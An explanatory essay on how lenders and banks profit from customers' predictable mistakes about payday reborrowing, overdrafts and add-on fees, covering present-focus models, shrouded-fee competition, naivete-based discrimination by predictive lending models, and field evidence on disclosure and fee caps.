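# AI systems that profit from borrowers' predictable mistakes

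## What is a predictable mistake, and how does a lender earn money from it?

Many consumer finance products earn more when customers misjudge their own future. A borrower who expects to clear a loan on payday but cannot may owe a fee, as may an account holder who wrongly believes there is enough money for the electricity bill. Lenders now use statistical models to decide who gets credit, on what terms, and which offers a customer sees. If a firm trains such a model to raise profit, and mistakes are profitable, the model may direct costly offers at the people most likely to make mistakes, even though nobody at the firm asked for that.

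Suppose a payday lender charges a borrower $15 to borrow $100 for two weeks, and she expects to repay the loan on her next payday. That day she pays only the $15 fee, which extends the loan by two weeks, and she does the same on the next four paydays. Twelve weeks after borrowing, she repays the $100 and pays a final $15 fee. She has paid $90 in fees for a loan she expected to cost $15.

Lenders state the price of credit as an annual percentage rate (APR), the cost of borrowing scaled up to a full year. Here $15 over 14 days is about $1.07 a day, or about $391 over 365 days, which is 391% of the sum borrowed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal regulator for consumer finance, works through this arithmetic in *What is an annual percentage rate (APR) and why is it higher*. On a credit card with a 30% APR, the same $100 costs about $1.25 for two weeks. The payday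 rate stays at 391% whether the borrower renews or not, and the lender must disclose it before she agrees. She may well have read the price correctly, but she misjudged how many times she would pay it.

That gap is a forecasting error, a systematic difference between what a customer expects to do or pay and what happens. A borrower whose car breaks down the day before payday has had bad luck, and across thousands of customers bad luck and good luck roughly cancel. But if borrowers as a group renew their loans more often than they expect, the errors don't cancel, and a lender can count on the extra fees. Economists call customers naive if they fail to foresee a later charge or their own later behaviour, and sophisticated if they foresee it, regardless of how intelligent they are.

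### The products

The CFPB's *What is a payday loan?* describes a payday loan as a loan, usually for $500 or less, that is due on the borrower's next payday, two to four weeks away. The borrower leaves a post-dated cheque or permission to debit a bank account. Lenders do not generally check whether the borrower can repay and still meet other bills. Many states cap the fee, at $10 to $30 per $100 borrowed. Some states let a borrower renew the loan by paying only the fee. Indiana does not allow this, but a borrower there can repay and immediately take out a new loan, up to five in a row from one lender before a seven-day wait. Both routes count as reborrowing. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a CFPB finding that borrowers followed more than 80% of payday loans in 2011–2012 with another within 30 days.

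Payday lenders can charge high prices and still earn thin margins. The same paper cites a 2009 Ernst & Young estimate that their pre-tax margins were below 9%, with operating costs making up 62% of all costs and defaulted loans 25%. With margins that thin, a customer who keeps renewing a loan is worth much more to the lender than one who borrows once.

Banks earn fees from a different mistake, which is making a payment that the account can't cover. The bank may pay anyway and charge an overdraft fee, or return the payment unpaid and charge a non-sufficient-funds (NSF) fee. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-06* (2022) notes that a bank takes on no credit risk when it returns a payment. *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports that none of the top 20 US banks charges an NSF fee, and that a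 few national banks, including Capital One and Citibank, charge no overdraft fee either. Other banks still charge overdraft fees. BMO Bank cut its fee from $36 to $15, then raised it to $20 in 2026. A federal rule would have lowered most overdraft fees to $5, but Congress overturned it in 2025 before it took effect.

Credit card debt "revolves" when the cardholder carries part of a balance past the due date. In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) describe a typical card as very cheap for customers who paid the full balance within the month's grace period, since they also got cash back and free rental-car insurance. The card was expensive for customers who carried over even $1, because they then owed interest on every purchase. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 now bars lenders from charging interest on the part of a balance that the customer has already paid off.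 Cash advance apps are the newest of these products. They advance a small sum before payday, collect it from the customer's bank account on payday, and earn money from subscriptions, fees for faster transfers, or tips.

### What people get wrong

The mistake in the opening example is underestimating reborrowing. Allcott and colleagues surveyed borrowers at a large Indiana lender and compared their predictions with what they later did. Newer customers underestimated their reborrowing far more than regular ones, which matters a great deal for how much of the industry's income depends on this mistake.

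A more mundane mistake is losing track of a balance. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) describes a naive account holder who fully understands the overdraft fee and plans to overdraw a little, when it is worth the fee. She then overdraws more than she planned because she mistimes some bills.

Customers also overlook add-ons, the avoidable extra charges that firms attach to a basic product. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) gives the example of a credit card with a $50 annual fee and a $25 late fee. A customer who values the card at $60 will pay late twice, so it will cost her $100 and she should refuse it. But she believes she will never pay late, so she expects it to cost $50 and accepts. She ends up $40 worse off than if she had declined.

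Another predictable mistake is believing that one will switch or cancel in time. Customers sign up for a low introductory rate, planning to move the balance before it ends, or for a free month, planning to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The average respondent spent more than three times their initial estimate.

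### Present focus in two numbers

Some of these errors are plain inattention. The reborrowing error often has another source, which economists call present focus: giving extra weight to the present, so that a person later borrows more than they earlier wanted to. The standard model writes a person's wellbeing, as it looks to them at time *t*, as

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

where u is wellbeing in a single period and δ is ordinary patience. The number β, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything that is not now. At β = 1 there is no present focus.

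People also hold a belief about their own future β, written β̃. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) introduced the version now in general use. A sophisticated person has β̃ equal to β. A completely naive person has β̃ = 1 and expects no self-control problem. A partially naive person has β̃ between β and 1, and so knows about the problem but underestimates it.

Suppose β is 0.8, β̃ is 0.9 and δ is 1, with discomfort measured in dollars. On the due date, the borrower can repay $115, or pay $15 now and $115 in two weeks. Renewing feels like 15 + 0.8 × 115 = $107, which is less than $115, so she renews. When she took the loan, she expected to repay because she wrongly used a weight of 0.9, which put renewing at 15 + 0.9 × 115 = $118.50. Two weeks later she faces the same choice and renews again, still sure she will repay next time. She stops only when something outside this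 calculation changes, such as a tax refund arriving.

If her belief is accurate and β is still 0.8, she knows that she will feel the same pull in two weeks. If she foresees one more renewal after this one, renewing costs 15 + 0.8 × (15 + 115) = $119, so she repays today. A long chain of renewals therefore requires both present focus and the mistaken belief. More generally, O'Donoghue and Rabin report from their earlier work that even mild self-control problems can cause severe procrastination in a completely naive person, but not in a completely sophisticated one.

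The values here are plausible. Allcott and colleagues put the average β of payday borrowers between 0.74 and 0.83, but they found a gap between β and β̃ as wide as this borrower's only among the least experienced quarter. They also note that people can mispredict their borrowing for other reasons, such as optimism about next month's income.

### Where the software comes in

A lending model is a statistical or machine-learning model that sets approval, price, credit limit or loan size. A recommender chooses which financial offers a person sees, and in what order. Developers build both from records of past customers, which pair what the firm knew at the start with what happened afterwards. The Indiana lender, for instance, held each customer's income, pay cycle, loan amount and an internal credit score from 0 to 1000. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the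 past outcomes, and the firm then applies the model to new people. The objective is the quantity that training or later tuning is meant to raise, such as profit per customer or clicks.

How a model ranks borrowers depends heavily on what it is built to predict. Suppose all the borrowers in a lender's records eventually repaid, but some paid $15 in fees and others paid $90. A model that predicts default treats them alike, while one that predicts fee income ranks the $90 borrowers higher. The records don't show whether those borrowers had planned on six terms or on one.

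Bar-Gill makes the corresponding point about prices. The most a customer will pay depends partly on preferences and partly on misperceptions. A seller who wants to charge that amount needs to know only the total, not how much of it comes from a mistake. Bar-Gill contrasts this with credit pricing based on the lender's own costs, where a safer borrower gets a cheaper loan. That use of data is much less objectionable, and he expects it to help consumers, but both kinds of pricing can use the same data.

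### Trap, learned exploitation or paid-for convenience

Three different situations can produce the same pattern of fees. One is a designed trap, in which people at the firm choose terms because customers will misjudge them. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* describes lenders who offer a cheap, fast repayment schedule that the borrower expects to follow, with a large penalty for delay that she ends up paying. The lender wrote these terms into the contract, so they can be inspected.

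In learned exploitation, a model directs offers or terms at people because of their forecasting errors, although no one told it to. Each product may be ordinary and honestly described. The Indiana lender and its main competitors display their fees and APRs in stores and online, so a customer who misjudges the cost there has misjudged her own future behavior. A model could still sort customers by how likely they are to make that mistake. Any harm would come from who receives which offer, which no single contract would reveal.

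Finally, some people use a costly service knowingly. Someone who pays $15 for two weeks' credit to avoid a $60 late charge on the rent has made a sensible purchase. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's overdraft example, one customer overdraws heavily because she values the convenience and another because she mistimes her bills. The amounts are identical, so they don't show which customer made a mistake. The situations can overlap, since a firm may set a penalty fee on purpose and then use a model to find the people who will pay it.

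### The correct-forecast test

The correct-forecast test separates mistakes from informed use by estimating how much of the profit would remain if the customer had foreseen the true cost. The answer depends on what the customer would have done instead, and for the $100 borrower there are several possibilities.

| Had she foreseen five renewals, she would have… | Fees the lender still collects |
|---|---|
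| borrowed and renewed five times anyway | $90 |
| borrowed, cut her spending, and renewed once | $30 |
| not borrowed | $0 |

Fees are only a stand-in for profit, since the lender also saves some costs when she borrows for less time. The unexpected-fee share is a simpler measure because it needs only the fees she expected and the fees she paid. It is the part of the fees paid that customers did not expect when they accepted, divided by all fees paid. For her it is 75/90, or 83%, in every row of the table. The share can overstate how much the lender depends on customers' mistakes, because some people who are surprised by a cost would have accepted it anyway. It can also understate that dependence. Half of the $100 from Bar-Gill's cardholder was unexpected, but with a correct forecast she would have refused the card and the issuer would have lost the full $100.

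Nobody observes what a customer would have done with correct foresight, so applying the test takes either an experiment or a model. Einav and colleagues came close to applying it to subscriptions. They studied the months in which a payment card expires or goes missing, when a subscriber usually has to enter new card details and therefore decide whether to stay. Cancellations jumped in those months at all ten services. From the size of the jump, they estimated that inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% over what the services would earn if every subscriber were fully attentive every month, so nearly half of a typical service's revenue depended on inattention.

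That calculation is still not quite the correct-forecast test, because it holds the initial subscribers fixed, while a person who knew that she would forget to cancel might never sign up. Some people do know. In a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, which the paper discusses, fewer readers signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. The same jump in cancellations could also come from the bother of cancelling, which a customer may have foreseen. If so, the estimated effect on revenue is even larger, at 120%, but much less of it has to involve a mistake.

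The test cannot distinguish a designed trap from learned exploitation, because in both cases the profit disappears once the customer is no longer mistaken. It also misses people who correctly predict their borrowing but want to borrow less. Allcott and colleagues distinguish the borrowing people do, the borrowing they predict and the borrowing they want, and the test compares only the first two. Many borrowers in their study expected to take another loan and would have paid for help avoiding it.

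The test also excludes borrowers who have no alternatives. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?*, show in a mathematical model that even a perfectly rational consumer can face early financial ruin when unavoidable payments reduce what she has. If a borrower knows that a loan will cost her $90 and nobody else will lend to her, the test attributes none of the lender's profit to a mistake. She may still have a strong case for a lower price, but it would have to rest on something other than a forecasting error.

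## Why does competition not remove the profit from mistakes?

Competition does not always remove the profit a bank earns from customers who misjudge their fees, even though a rival should be able to warn those customers, offer them a better deal and win their business. US banks and credit unions still earned over $12 billion from overdraft and NSF fees in 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *The $12 Billion Overdraft Trap* (2026). In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson showed how such fees can survive even when firms compete hard and can advertise for free.

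In one example, a Hilton room costs the hotel $100 to supply. Each guest also spends $20 on add-ons such as parking and phone calls, which are assumed to cost the hotel nothing. No guest thinks about these charges when booking. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, since the $20 from add-ons covers the rest of the cost. A rival chain called Transparent then charges $100, makes its add-ons free and warns travellers about Hilton's charges. A traveller who hears the warning learns to avoid them by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to $10 for her. Her total at Hilton is now $90, including the inconvenience, which is still less than Transparent's $100. She therefore stays at Hilton and saves money because of the warning, while Transparent gains no customer.

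### The model in three periods

In the general model, firms sell a basic product and an add-on. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a bank account that charges a fee when the balance falls too low, and they note that the same reasoning covers overdraft fees.

In period 0, each bank sets a price for the account and a fee, and decides whether to advertise the fee or hide it. Advertising costs nothing, so a hidden fee is a shrouded attribute, meaning a price or feature that a firm hides even though it could reveal it for almost nothing. In period 1, customers choose a bank. Sophisticated customers take the fee into account, and estimate it if it is hidden. Naive customers, whom Gabaix and Laibson call myopic, compare only the account prices unless an advertisement makes them notice the fee. Anyone aware of the fee can spend effort e on a precaution against it, such as moving money into the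 account. In period 2, everyone sees the fee, and those who took no precaution pay it.

The fee has a ceiling, p̄, which is higher than e. Above it, customers would close the account or complain, or the bank would break the law. A bank that hides its fee has no reason to charge less than p̄, because a lower hidden fee attracts no extra customers. Sophisticated customers can work this out, so they take precautions to avoid the fee. If everyone reasoned this way, no one would pay a hidden fee, and banks would do better to advertise a lower one.

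With some naive customers in the market, a bank has a real choice. It can hide the fee and collect p̄ from the naive share of its customers, α. Or it can advertise the fee and collect it from everyone, but then it can charge at most e, because at any higher price informed customers would take precautions instead. Hiding brings in αp̄ per customer and advertising brings in e. Proposition 1 follows from that comparison. Firms hide the fee when

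α > e/p̄

and the account then sells at −αp̄ + μ, with a fee of p̄. Below the threshold, firms advertise a fee of e and sell the account at −e + μ. Here μ is the average profit per customer, which depends on how strongly firms compete and is zero under perfect competition. The model sets the bank's costs to zero, so a negative price means that the bank sells the account below cost, for instance by giving new customers cash.

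### A bank with a $35 fee

Suppose the highest feasible fee is $35, avoiding it takes effort worth $10, 40% of customers are naive, and competition is perfect. Banks hide the fee if the naive share of customers is above 10/35, or about 29%, so here they hide it. Each account comes with a gift worth $14, which equals the average fee revenue per account (0.4 × $35).

| | Sophisticated customer | Naive customer |
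|---|---|---|
| Gift | +$14 | +$14 |
| Effort to avoid the fee | −$10 | none |
| Fee | none | −$35 |
| Customer's net gain | +$4 | −$21 |
| Bank's profit on the customer | −$14 | +$21 |

The bank breaks even, because 60% of its customers cost it $14 each and 40% bring in $21 each. Competition has removed its overall profit but left the fee in place, and the fee income pays for everyone's gift. If one naive customer learned to foresee the fee, the bank would lose $14 on her instead of earning $21.

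Customers lose $6 each on average (0.4 × 21 − 0.6 × 4), which equals the social loss in Proposition 2, (1 − α)e, or 0.6 × 10. The fee only transfers money and the service costs the bank nothing to provide, so the whole loss is the effort sophisticated customers spend on avoiding the service. A little education therefore increases the loss. If the naive share fell from 40% to 30%, banks would still hide the fee, more people would make the effort to avoid it, and the loss would rise to $7. The loss would disappear only if the naive share fell below 29%, because banks would then advertise a $10 fee.

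### The curse of debiasing

The economist Carl Shapiro had argued in 1995 that competition would prevent this. He was writing about equipment makers that overcharge for what their customers need later. Such a maker could raise the price of its machine towards cost, cut its later prices towards cost, and tell buyers that the total was no higher than elsewhere. This would eliminate the waste, and the maker could keep part of the saving as profit.

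In the bank example, removing the fee would save $10 for each customer who now takes precautions to avoid it. But her current bank gives her $14, funded by other customers' fees. She gains $4 by staying and taking precautions, and would gain nothing from a rival's account with no gift and no fee. The rival could match the $14 gift and openly charge $10, the most an informed customer will pay, but it would then lose $4 on every account. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Explaining the fee to a customer makes her less profitable, and she then prefers the banks that hide it.

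Shapiro's argument holds in some markets. Gabaix and Laibson divide the subsidy that sophisticated customers receive by the waste that the high fee causes, and banks keep hiding the fee if the ratio is above 1. Here the subsidy is $14 and the waste is $10, so the ratio is 1.4. If avoiding the fee took $20 of effort, the ratio would be 0.7, and a bank could gain by advertising a lower fee.

The bank would also like to lose its sophisticated customers. But cutting the gift would drive away naive customers as well, because they choose their bank by the gift. A bank that could tell the two groups apart in advance would not have this problem.

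A Chase credit card offer from the time affected the two groups differently. Chase charged 0% interest on debt transferred from another card, but the fine print allowed it to put a customer's payments towards that debt first. A customer who transferred debt and never shopped with the card had an interest-free loan. If she also shopped with it, she could not start paying off her purchases, which might carry a high rate, until she had repaid all the transferred debt.

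The fee doesn't have to be secret. Gabaix and Laibson report that their results also hold if naive customers underestimate how much they will use the add-on. The payday borrower made that kind of mistake when she read the $15 fee correctly but misjudged how many times she would pay it.

Open fees are also a possible outcome. Suppose advertising reaches half of the naive customers, and every other bank already advertises its fee. Only 20% of customers are then still naive, so a bank that hid a $35 fee would collect an average of $7 per customer, less than the $10 it gets by advertising the fee. A market that begins with open fees can therefore stay that way, but if every bank begins by hiding its fee, none gains by being the first to advertise it.

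### A test with 108,000 bank customers

If the theory is right, customers should underestimate what an add-on will cost them, and a firm that draws attention to the cost should lose business. *Unshrouding*, by Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues, tested this in late 2012 with Yapı Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks. Its overdrafts cost 60% a year, while credit cards usually cost much less. Turkish banks' online account pages typically highlighted the sum of a customer's balance and her unused overdraft limit, which made it hard to see whether she was already overdrawn.

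The researchers studied 108,000 bank customers who had an overdraft facility but had not used it in the previous three months. On 15 September, the bank texted each customer one of six randomly assigned promotions. Half the customers received an offer of 50% off overdraft interest, alone or with a discount on debit card use or automatic bill payment. A sixth received a reminder that they had an overdraft, which stated the limit but not the price. The remaining third received only a debit card or bill payment discount, with no mention of overdrafts. The bank sent some people the message once and others every 10 or 20 days, until mid-November or mid-December. As a pilot, it had also sent the plain reminder to a random half of the sample on 30 August.

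About 31% of customers overdrew during the experiment. The messages changed that share as follows.

| Message | Compared with | Change in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder without a price | No mention of overdrafts | +0.9 (0.4) |
| Half-price overdraft, all versions | Reminder without a price | −1.2 (0.4) |
| Half-price overdraft alone | Reminder without a price | −0.7 (0.5) |
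| With bill payment discount | Reminder without a price | −1.4 (0.5) |
| With debit card discount | Reminder without a price | −1.7 (0.5) |

Customers who were offered the overdraft at half price borrowed less than those who were only told that it existed. If they had understood the price, they would have borrowed at least as much after the discount. Part of the gap arises because the reminder itself encouraged borrowing. Subtracting one estimate from the other puts the discount group only about 0.3 points below customers who heard nothing about overdrafts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The bank's offer to give up half its interest therefore produced no detectable increase in borrowing.

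The word "interest" may have reminded customers of a cost they had not been thinking about. Alan and colleagues considered whether customers distrusted a generous offer, but that is less plausible because the bill payment discount worked normally, raising sign-ups by 0.4 points, and customers who received the overdraft discount did not cut back on the bank's other services. A single message had no detectable effect, and the effects of repeated messages faded within about two months of the campaign's end. A rival or a consumer group would therefore have to keep paying for its warnings, while the bank could counter them with cheerful reminders that the overdraft was there.

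The experiment tests the customers' side of the theory better than the competitive side. Yapı Kredi mentioned the price only when cutting it and never stated the 60% rate, so a blunter message might have had a larger effect. Everyone in the sample was already a customer of the bank, and the researchers did not observe a rival trying to win them over. Experiments on payday borrowers, whose mistakes are more often about their own future borrowing, test disclosure more directly.

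### When firms keep the profit

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, competition leads firms to return the fee income to customers as gifts. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) asked what happens when firms can't make the gifts large enough to return all of it. A card issuer that pays people to take its card will attract some who take the money and use a different card. Issuers therefore behave as if the upfront price had a floor of about zero. The paper argues that banks probably face a similar floor, which would explain why many accounts cost exactly nothing to hold.

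In this model, customers can't avoid the hidden charges, and one firm can inform the whole market for free. Suppose an account costs $20 to run and carries $50 in hidden charges. With no floor on the upfront price, competition would drive that price down to −$30 and profit to zero. With a floor at $0, banks earn $30 on every account. If ten banks share the market equally, each earns $3 per customer in the whole market.

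One bank could reveal the hidden charges and try to win every customer, but it could then charge no more than the account is worth to someone who understands it. If that is $30, the bank would earn $10 per customer in the market instead of $3, so banks would stop hiding the charges and prices would fall to cost. More competitors help in this case, because with only two banks, each already earns $15 per customer in the market and has no reason to reveal the charges.

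If the account is worth only $15 to an informed customer but costs $20 to run, no bank can sell it openly at a profit. No bank therefore gains by revealing the charges, however many banks enter the market. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that hidden charges are safest from competition on products that customers would be better off without.

A better product does not remove the profit from mistakes, because naive customers stay with the worse one, whose upfront price looks lower. Sophisticated customers switch, for example by choosing a low-fee debit card over a credit card on which they expect to overborrow. Competition drives the profit margin on the better product to zero, so the firms selling it gain little by educating customers. A firm with a large enough cost advantage in the better product does have a reason to educate them. Heidhues and colleagues suggest Vanguard, which specialises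 in low-fee index funds, as a possible example, though they expect such efforts to be limited.

A company can profit on each customer without earning high profits overall, because it may spend the money on marketing or on entering the market. Payday lenders' thin margins are therefore not evidence against the theory.

### What a fee cap changes

Gabaix and Laibson's threshold depends on the highest feasible fee, so a legal cap can change whether banks hide it. In the bank example, banks would still hide the fee under a $30 cap, but the gift would shrink to $12. A naive customer would lose $18 instead of $21, and a sophisticated one would gain $2 instead of $4. Under a cap below $25, hiding the fee would bring in less than $10 per customer, so banks would do better to advertise a $10 fee.

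If the price floor does not bind, sophisticated customers pay for part of a fee reduction through smaller gifts. If it binds, customers get the full benefit of the lower fee and firms bear the cost. Evidence from US credit cards looks more like the second case. Using data on more than 150 million accounts, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, found that the fee limits in the Credit CARD Act of 2009 cut borrowing costs by an annualised 1.7% of average daily balances, and by more than 5.5% for customers with the lowest credit scores. Heidhues and colleagues cite evidence that issuers did not make up the loss by raising other fees or lending less. Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, cite an estimate that the Act saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year.

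Overdrafts provide evidence on the other side. *Who Pays the Price?* (Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan, 2021) examined US banks that gained more freedom from fee caps. The banks raised their overdraft fees, but they also covered more overdrafts and made accounts easier to get, and more low-income households opened one. The increase in account ownership lasted, which suggests that these households still valued their accounts after learning what they cost. This result is close to Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which fee income pays for cheaper accounts. It also means that a strict cap could leave some people without a bank account. Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan acknowledge that inattentive customers may not have benefited.

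A cap is not a complete remedy in either model. Gabaix and Laibson warn that such price controls often do more harm than good. Heidhues and colleagues are more favourable to caps, but point out that limiting one hidden charge gives firms a stronger reason to invent another.

### Customers who learn

A customer who pays a fee every few months has plenty of chances to notice it. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to allow for this. Sophisticated customers face the fee T_S times. Naive customers pay it T_MM times, then learn, and make the sophisticated choice the remaining T_MS times. Proposition 3 says that firms can sustain hidden fees if

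α > (e/p̄) × max(T_S, T_MM + T_MS) / T_MM

Suppose the $35 fee comes up every month for a year. If naive customers take nine months to learn, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.38, and a bank whose customers are 40% naive can still hide the fee. If they learn after three months, the threshold rises above 1, so the condition fails even if every customer starts out naive.

Real customers do learn from their mistakes, but not all of them, and not permanently. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013) studied four million monthly card statements and found that fee payments fell by 75% over an account's first four years. Paying a fee one month reduced fee payments the next month by 40%. But the effect of this learning faded by at least 10% a month. Lower-income borrowers learned half as fast as higher-income borrowers and forgot twice as fast.

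Gathergood and colleagues studied how people avoid late fees, using data on about 243,000 new cards from five UK issuers. Late fees fell sharply in the first few months, entirely because some customers switched to automatic payments after paying late. Those who kept paying by hand still had roughly a 20% chance of a late fee each month. They did not lack the money, since they had less debt and made slightly larger repayments on average than the customers who switched, but they tended to live in areas with lower incomes and less education. So some customers keep paying late fees even as others learn to avoid them, and new customers and new kinds of fee add to the group that pays.

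### Reputation and the banks that dropped the fee

Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff suggested in 2003 that firms with high add-on prices are themselves short-sighted, because low add-on prices would earn them a good reputation and higher long-run profits. Some US banks have acted as if they agreed. Capital One ended all overdraft fees in 2021, according to Checkbook's *Overdraft Fees Remain Costly*. At least ten large banks softened their terms from that year on, apparently under threat from online banks with low or no fees, according to EMARKETER's *The overdraft fee fight died with a whimper*. Shapiro expected this kind of competition, which the simple version of the curse of debiasing does not predict.

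Banks' cuts to overdraft fees have not gone very far, though. EMARKETER reports that overdraft income at several of the largest banks rose again in the first nine months of 2025, when JPMorgan Chase alone took in $815 million. Congress cancelled the federal cap on overdraft fees that year, so the earlier cuts may have been partly a response to the threat of regulation as well as to competition.

The softer terms also helped some customers much more than others. Sharada Sridhar, a co-author of a study of these changes, told Money that concessions such as a 24-hour grace period mainly benefited higher-income households, because they had the cash to cover the shortfall in time. A grace period doesn't help customers who know about the fee but won't have the money until payday. Ending NSF fees altogether helped households at every income level.

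## What changes when a lender can predict who will make the mistake?

The banks in the last section made everyone the same offer, so customers who avoided the fee received a gift funded by other customers' fees. A bank that could tell the two groups apart could stop giving the gift to customers who never pay the fee and set a higher fee for those who will. Heidhues and Kőszegi named this practice naivete-based discrimination, which means offering customers different terms according to how likely they are to be naive.

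A bank can't get naive and sophisticated customers to sort themselves by offering a choice, such as a basic and a premium account, as firms often do. A naive customer believes she will behave just as a sophisticated one does, so both pick the same account from any menu. The bank needs outside information about who is likely to be wrong about their own behavior, and a predictive model can supply it.

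### The overdraft fee with and without prediction

Heidhues and Kőszegi begin with a simple example of a bank that has no rivals and no costs. It charges a maintenance fee and an overdraft fee, *a*, for each dollar overdrawn. An account without overdrafts is worth $3 to every customer. Customers plan to overdraw by 2 − *a* dollars, so they plan on $2 if overdrafts are free and nothing if the fee is $2. Free overdrafts are worth $2 to them, so an account with free overdrafts is worth $5. Naive customers overdraw by $2 more than they planned because they mistime their bills, and they get no benefit from the extra $2.

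A fee of *a* deters overdrafts that would have been worth a²/2 to the customer and would have cost the bank nothing. The bank has to lower the maintenance fee to make up for that loss, or customers will refuse the account. In return it collects an unexpected 2a from each naive customer. If naive customers make up a share α of the total, the bank's profit per account is

5 − a²/2 + 2αa

and it is highest at a = 2α. Total welfare, which adds the bank's profit to the customers' gains and losses, is 5 − a²/2, or 5 − 2α² at that fee.

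If the bank knows who is naive, it applies the same rule to each group separately. α is 0 among sophisticated customers and 1 among naive customers, so the bank sets their fees at $0 and $2. Average welfare falls to 5 − 2α for any overall share α between 0 and 1, because α² is smaller than α.

Suppose a quarter of customers are naive.

| Customer | Maintenance fee | Overdraft fees paid | Customer's net gain | Bank's profit |
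|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, one offer for all | $4.125 | $0.75 | $0 | $4.875 |
| Naive, one offer for all | $4.125 | $1.75 | −$1 | $5.875 |
| Sophisticated, separate offer | $5 | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| Naive, separate offer | $3 | $4 | −$4 | $7 |

Prediction lowers welfare from $4.875 to $4.50 per account. The average overdraft fee is 50 cents per dollar in both cases, but waste grows with the square of the fee, so charging a quarter of customers $2 wastes four times as much as charging everyone 50 cents. Naive customers lose an extra $3 each, which averages 75 cents across all accounts. Half of that goes to the bank, raising its average profit from $5.125 to $5.50, and the other half is the welfare loss.

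The naive customer's maintenance fee falls from about $4.13 to $3, but the total she pays rises from about $5.88 to $7. Anyone comparing only advertised prices would conclude that the bank had given her a discount.

The correct-forecast test gives a similar result. If every customer foresaw her overdrafts, the bank would charge a $5 maintenance fee and no overdraft fee, and earn $5 per account. Mistakes therefore add 12.5 cents per account to its profit when it can't tell customers apart and 50 cents when it can.

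Real predictions are less accurate than this. Suppose a model can only sort customers into two equal groups, one 40% naive and the other 10% naive. The bank charges the first group 80 cents per dollar and the second 20 cents, and welfare falls by 4.5 cents instead of 37.5. In this example the loss grows with the square of the gap between the groups, so a weak model does little harm, and each improvement adds more harm than the last.

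### When heavy overdrafting is a preference

Now suppose the heavy users overdraw by the extra $2 because they value the convenience. An account with free overdrafts is worth $11 to them and $5 to everyone else. If heavy users are a quarter of customers and the bank makes a single offer, it charges the same fees as before, about $4.13 for the account and 50 cents per dollar overdrawn. It would like to charge heavy users more for the account, but a higher price would drive the others away, so it collects some of the extra money through the overdraft fee.

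A bank that can identify the heavy users drops the overdraft fee for everyone. It charges heavy users $11 for the account and light users $5. Heavy users lose their $5 gain, but nobody passes up a useful overdraft, and average welfare rises from $6.375 to $6.50. If heavy users were the majority, prediction could help without hurting anyone, because a bank limited to one offer would charge $11 and lose the light users, while separate offers would let it serve both groups.

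A customer who knows she will use the overdraft heavily will agree to pay for it upfront in the maintenance fee. A naive customer won't, because she thinks the account is worth $5, so the bank can profit from her extra overdrafts only by charging for them later. A model that accurately predicts heavy use could therefore lead to lower overdraft fees if customers expect that use, or higher ones if they don't.

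### Competition returns the money but keeps the fee

Strong competition would eliminate the overdraft fee in the preference case, with or without prediction. It doesn't when the heavy use is a mistake, because a naive customer doesn't expect to pay for those overdrafts and so won't switch to a bank that charges less for them. Banks compete for her on the maintenance fee instead.

When a quarter of customers are naive and banks make no profit, each bank pays customers $1 to open an account and charges 50 cents per dollar overdrawn. A sophisticated customer gains $5.125 and a naive one gains $4.125. If all banks can predict who is naive, the sophisticated customer gets a free account with free overdrafts, worth $5 to her. The naive customer gets $4 for opening an account, pays the $4 back in overdraft fees, and gives up the overdrafts she would have found useful, so her net gain is $3.

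Both groups are worse off, and the banks earn nothing extra. Each bank still has a reason to use the prediction, because a bank that kept making everyone a single offer would lose customers to rivals with more tempting offers for naive people. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that basic models of price discrimination based on preferences never produce this outcome.

### Who bears the waste

How prediction affects welfare depends on whose transactions the hidden charge distorts. In the overdraft example, it distorts everyone's, because both groups cut back on useful overdrafts. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that prediction lowers welfare in such markets as long as the waste does not accelerate too sharply as the charge rises, a condition they consider weak.

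Heidhues and Kőszegi's leading application is credit. Borrowers with present focus expect to repay early, but naive ones then put it off and pay interest. The lender sets the highest interest rate at which a naive borrower will still delay, which is 25% if her β is 0.8. It also lends more than is useful, because a bigger loan earns more unexpected interest. If a quarter of borrowers are naive and the lender can't identify them, it lends until the last dollar is worth only about 94 cents to the borrower. If it can identify them, it lends sophisticated borrowers the right amount and naive ones so much that the last dollar is worth 75 cents. Identifying naive borrowers raises total lending, which is already too high, if borrowers are "prudent" in the economists' sense, meaning that uncertainty makes them save more, as most people in the studies they cite are. The predicted harm from a lending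 model that sets credit limits is therefore a larger loan as well as a higher price.

Perfect prediction raises welfare in markets where only sophisticated customers bear the waste. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe mobile phone plans with a limited number of minutes and a high price for extra ones. All customers expect to skip their least important calls, but naive customers lose track of their minutes and make those calls anyway. The only waste is the calls that sophisticated customers skip. A phone company that could tell the two groups apart would give sophisticated customers unlimited minutes, and they would stop rationing their calls. It would charge naive customers for extra minutes without changing how much they called.

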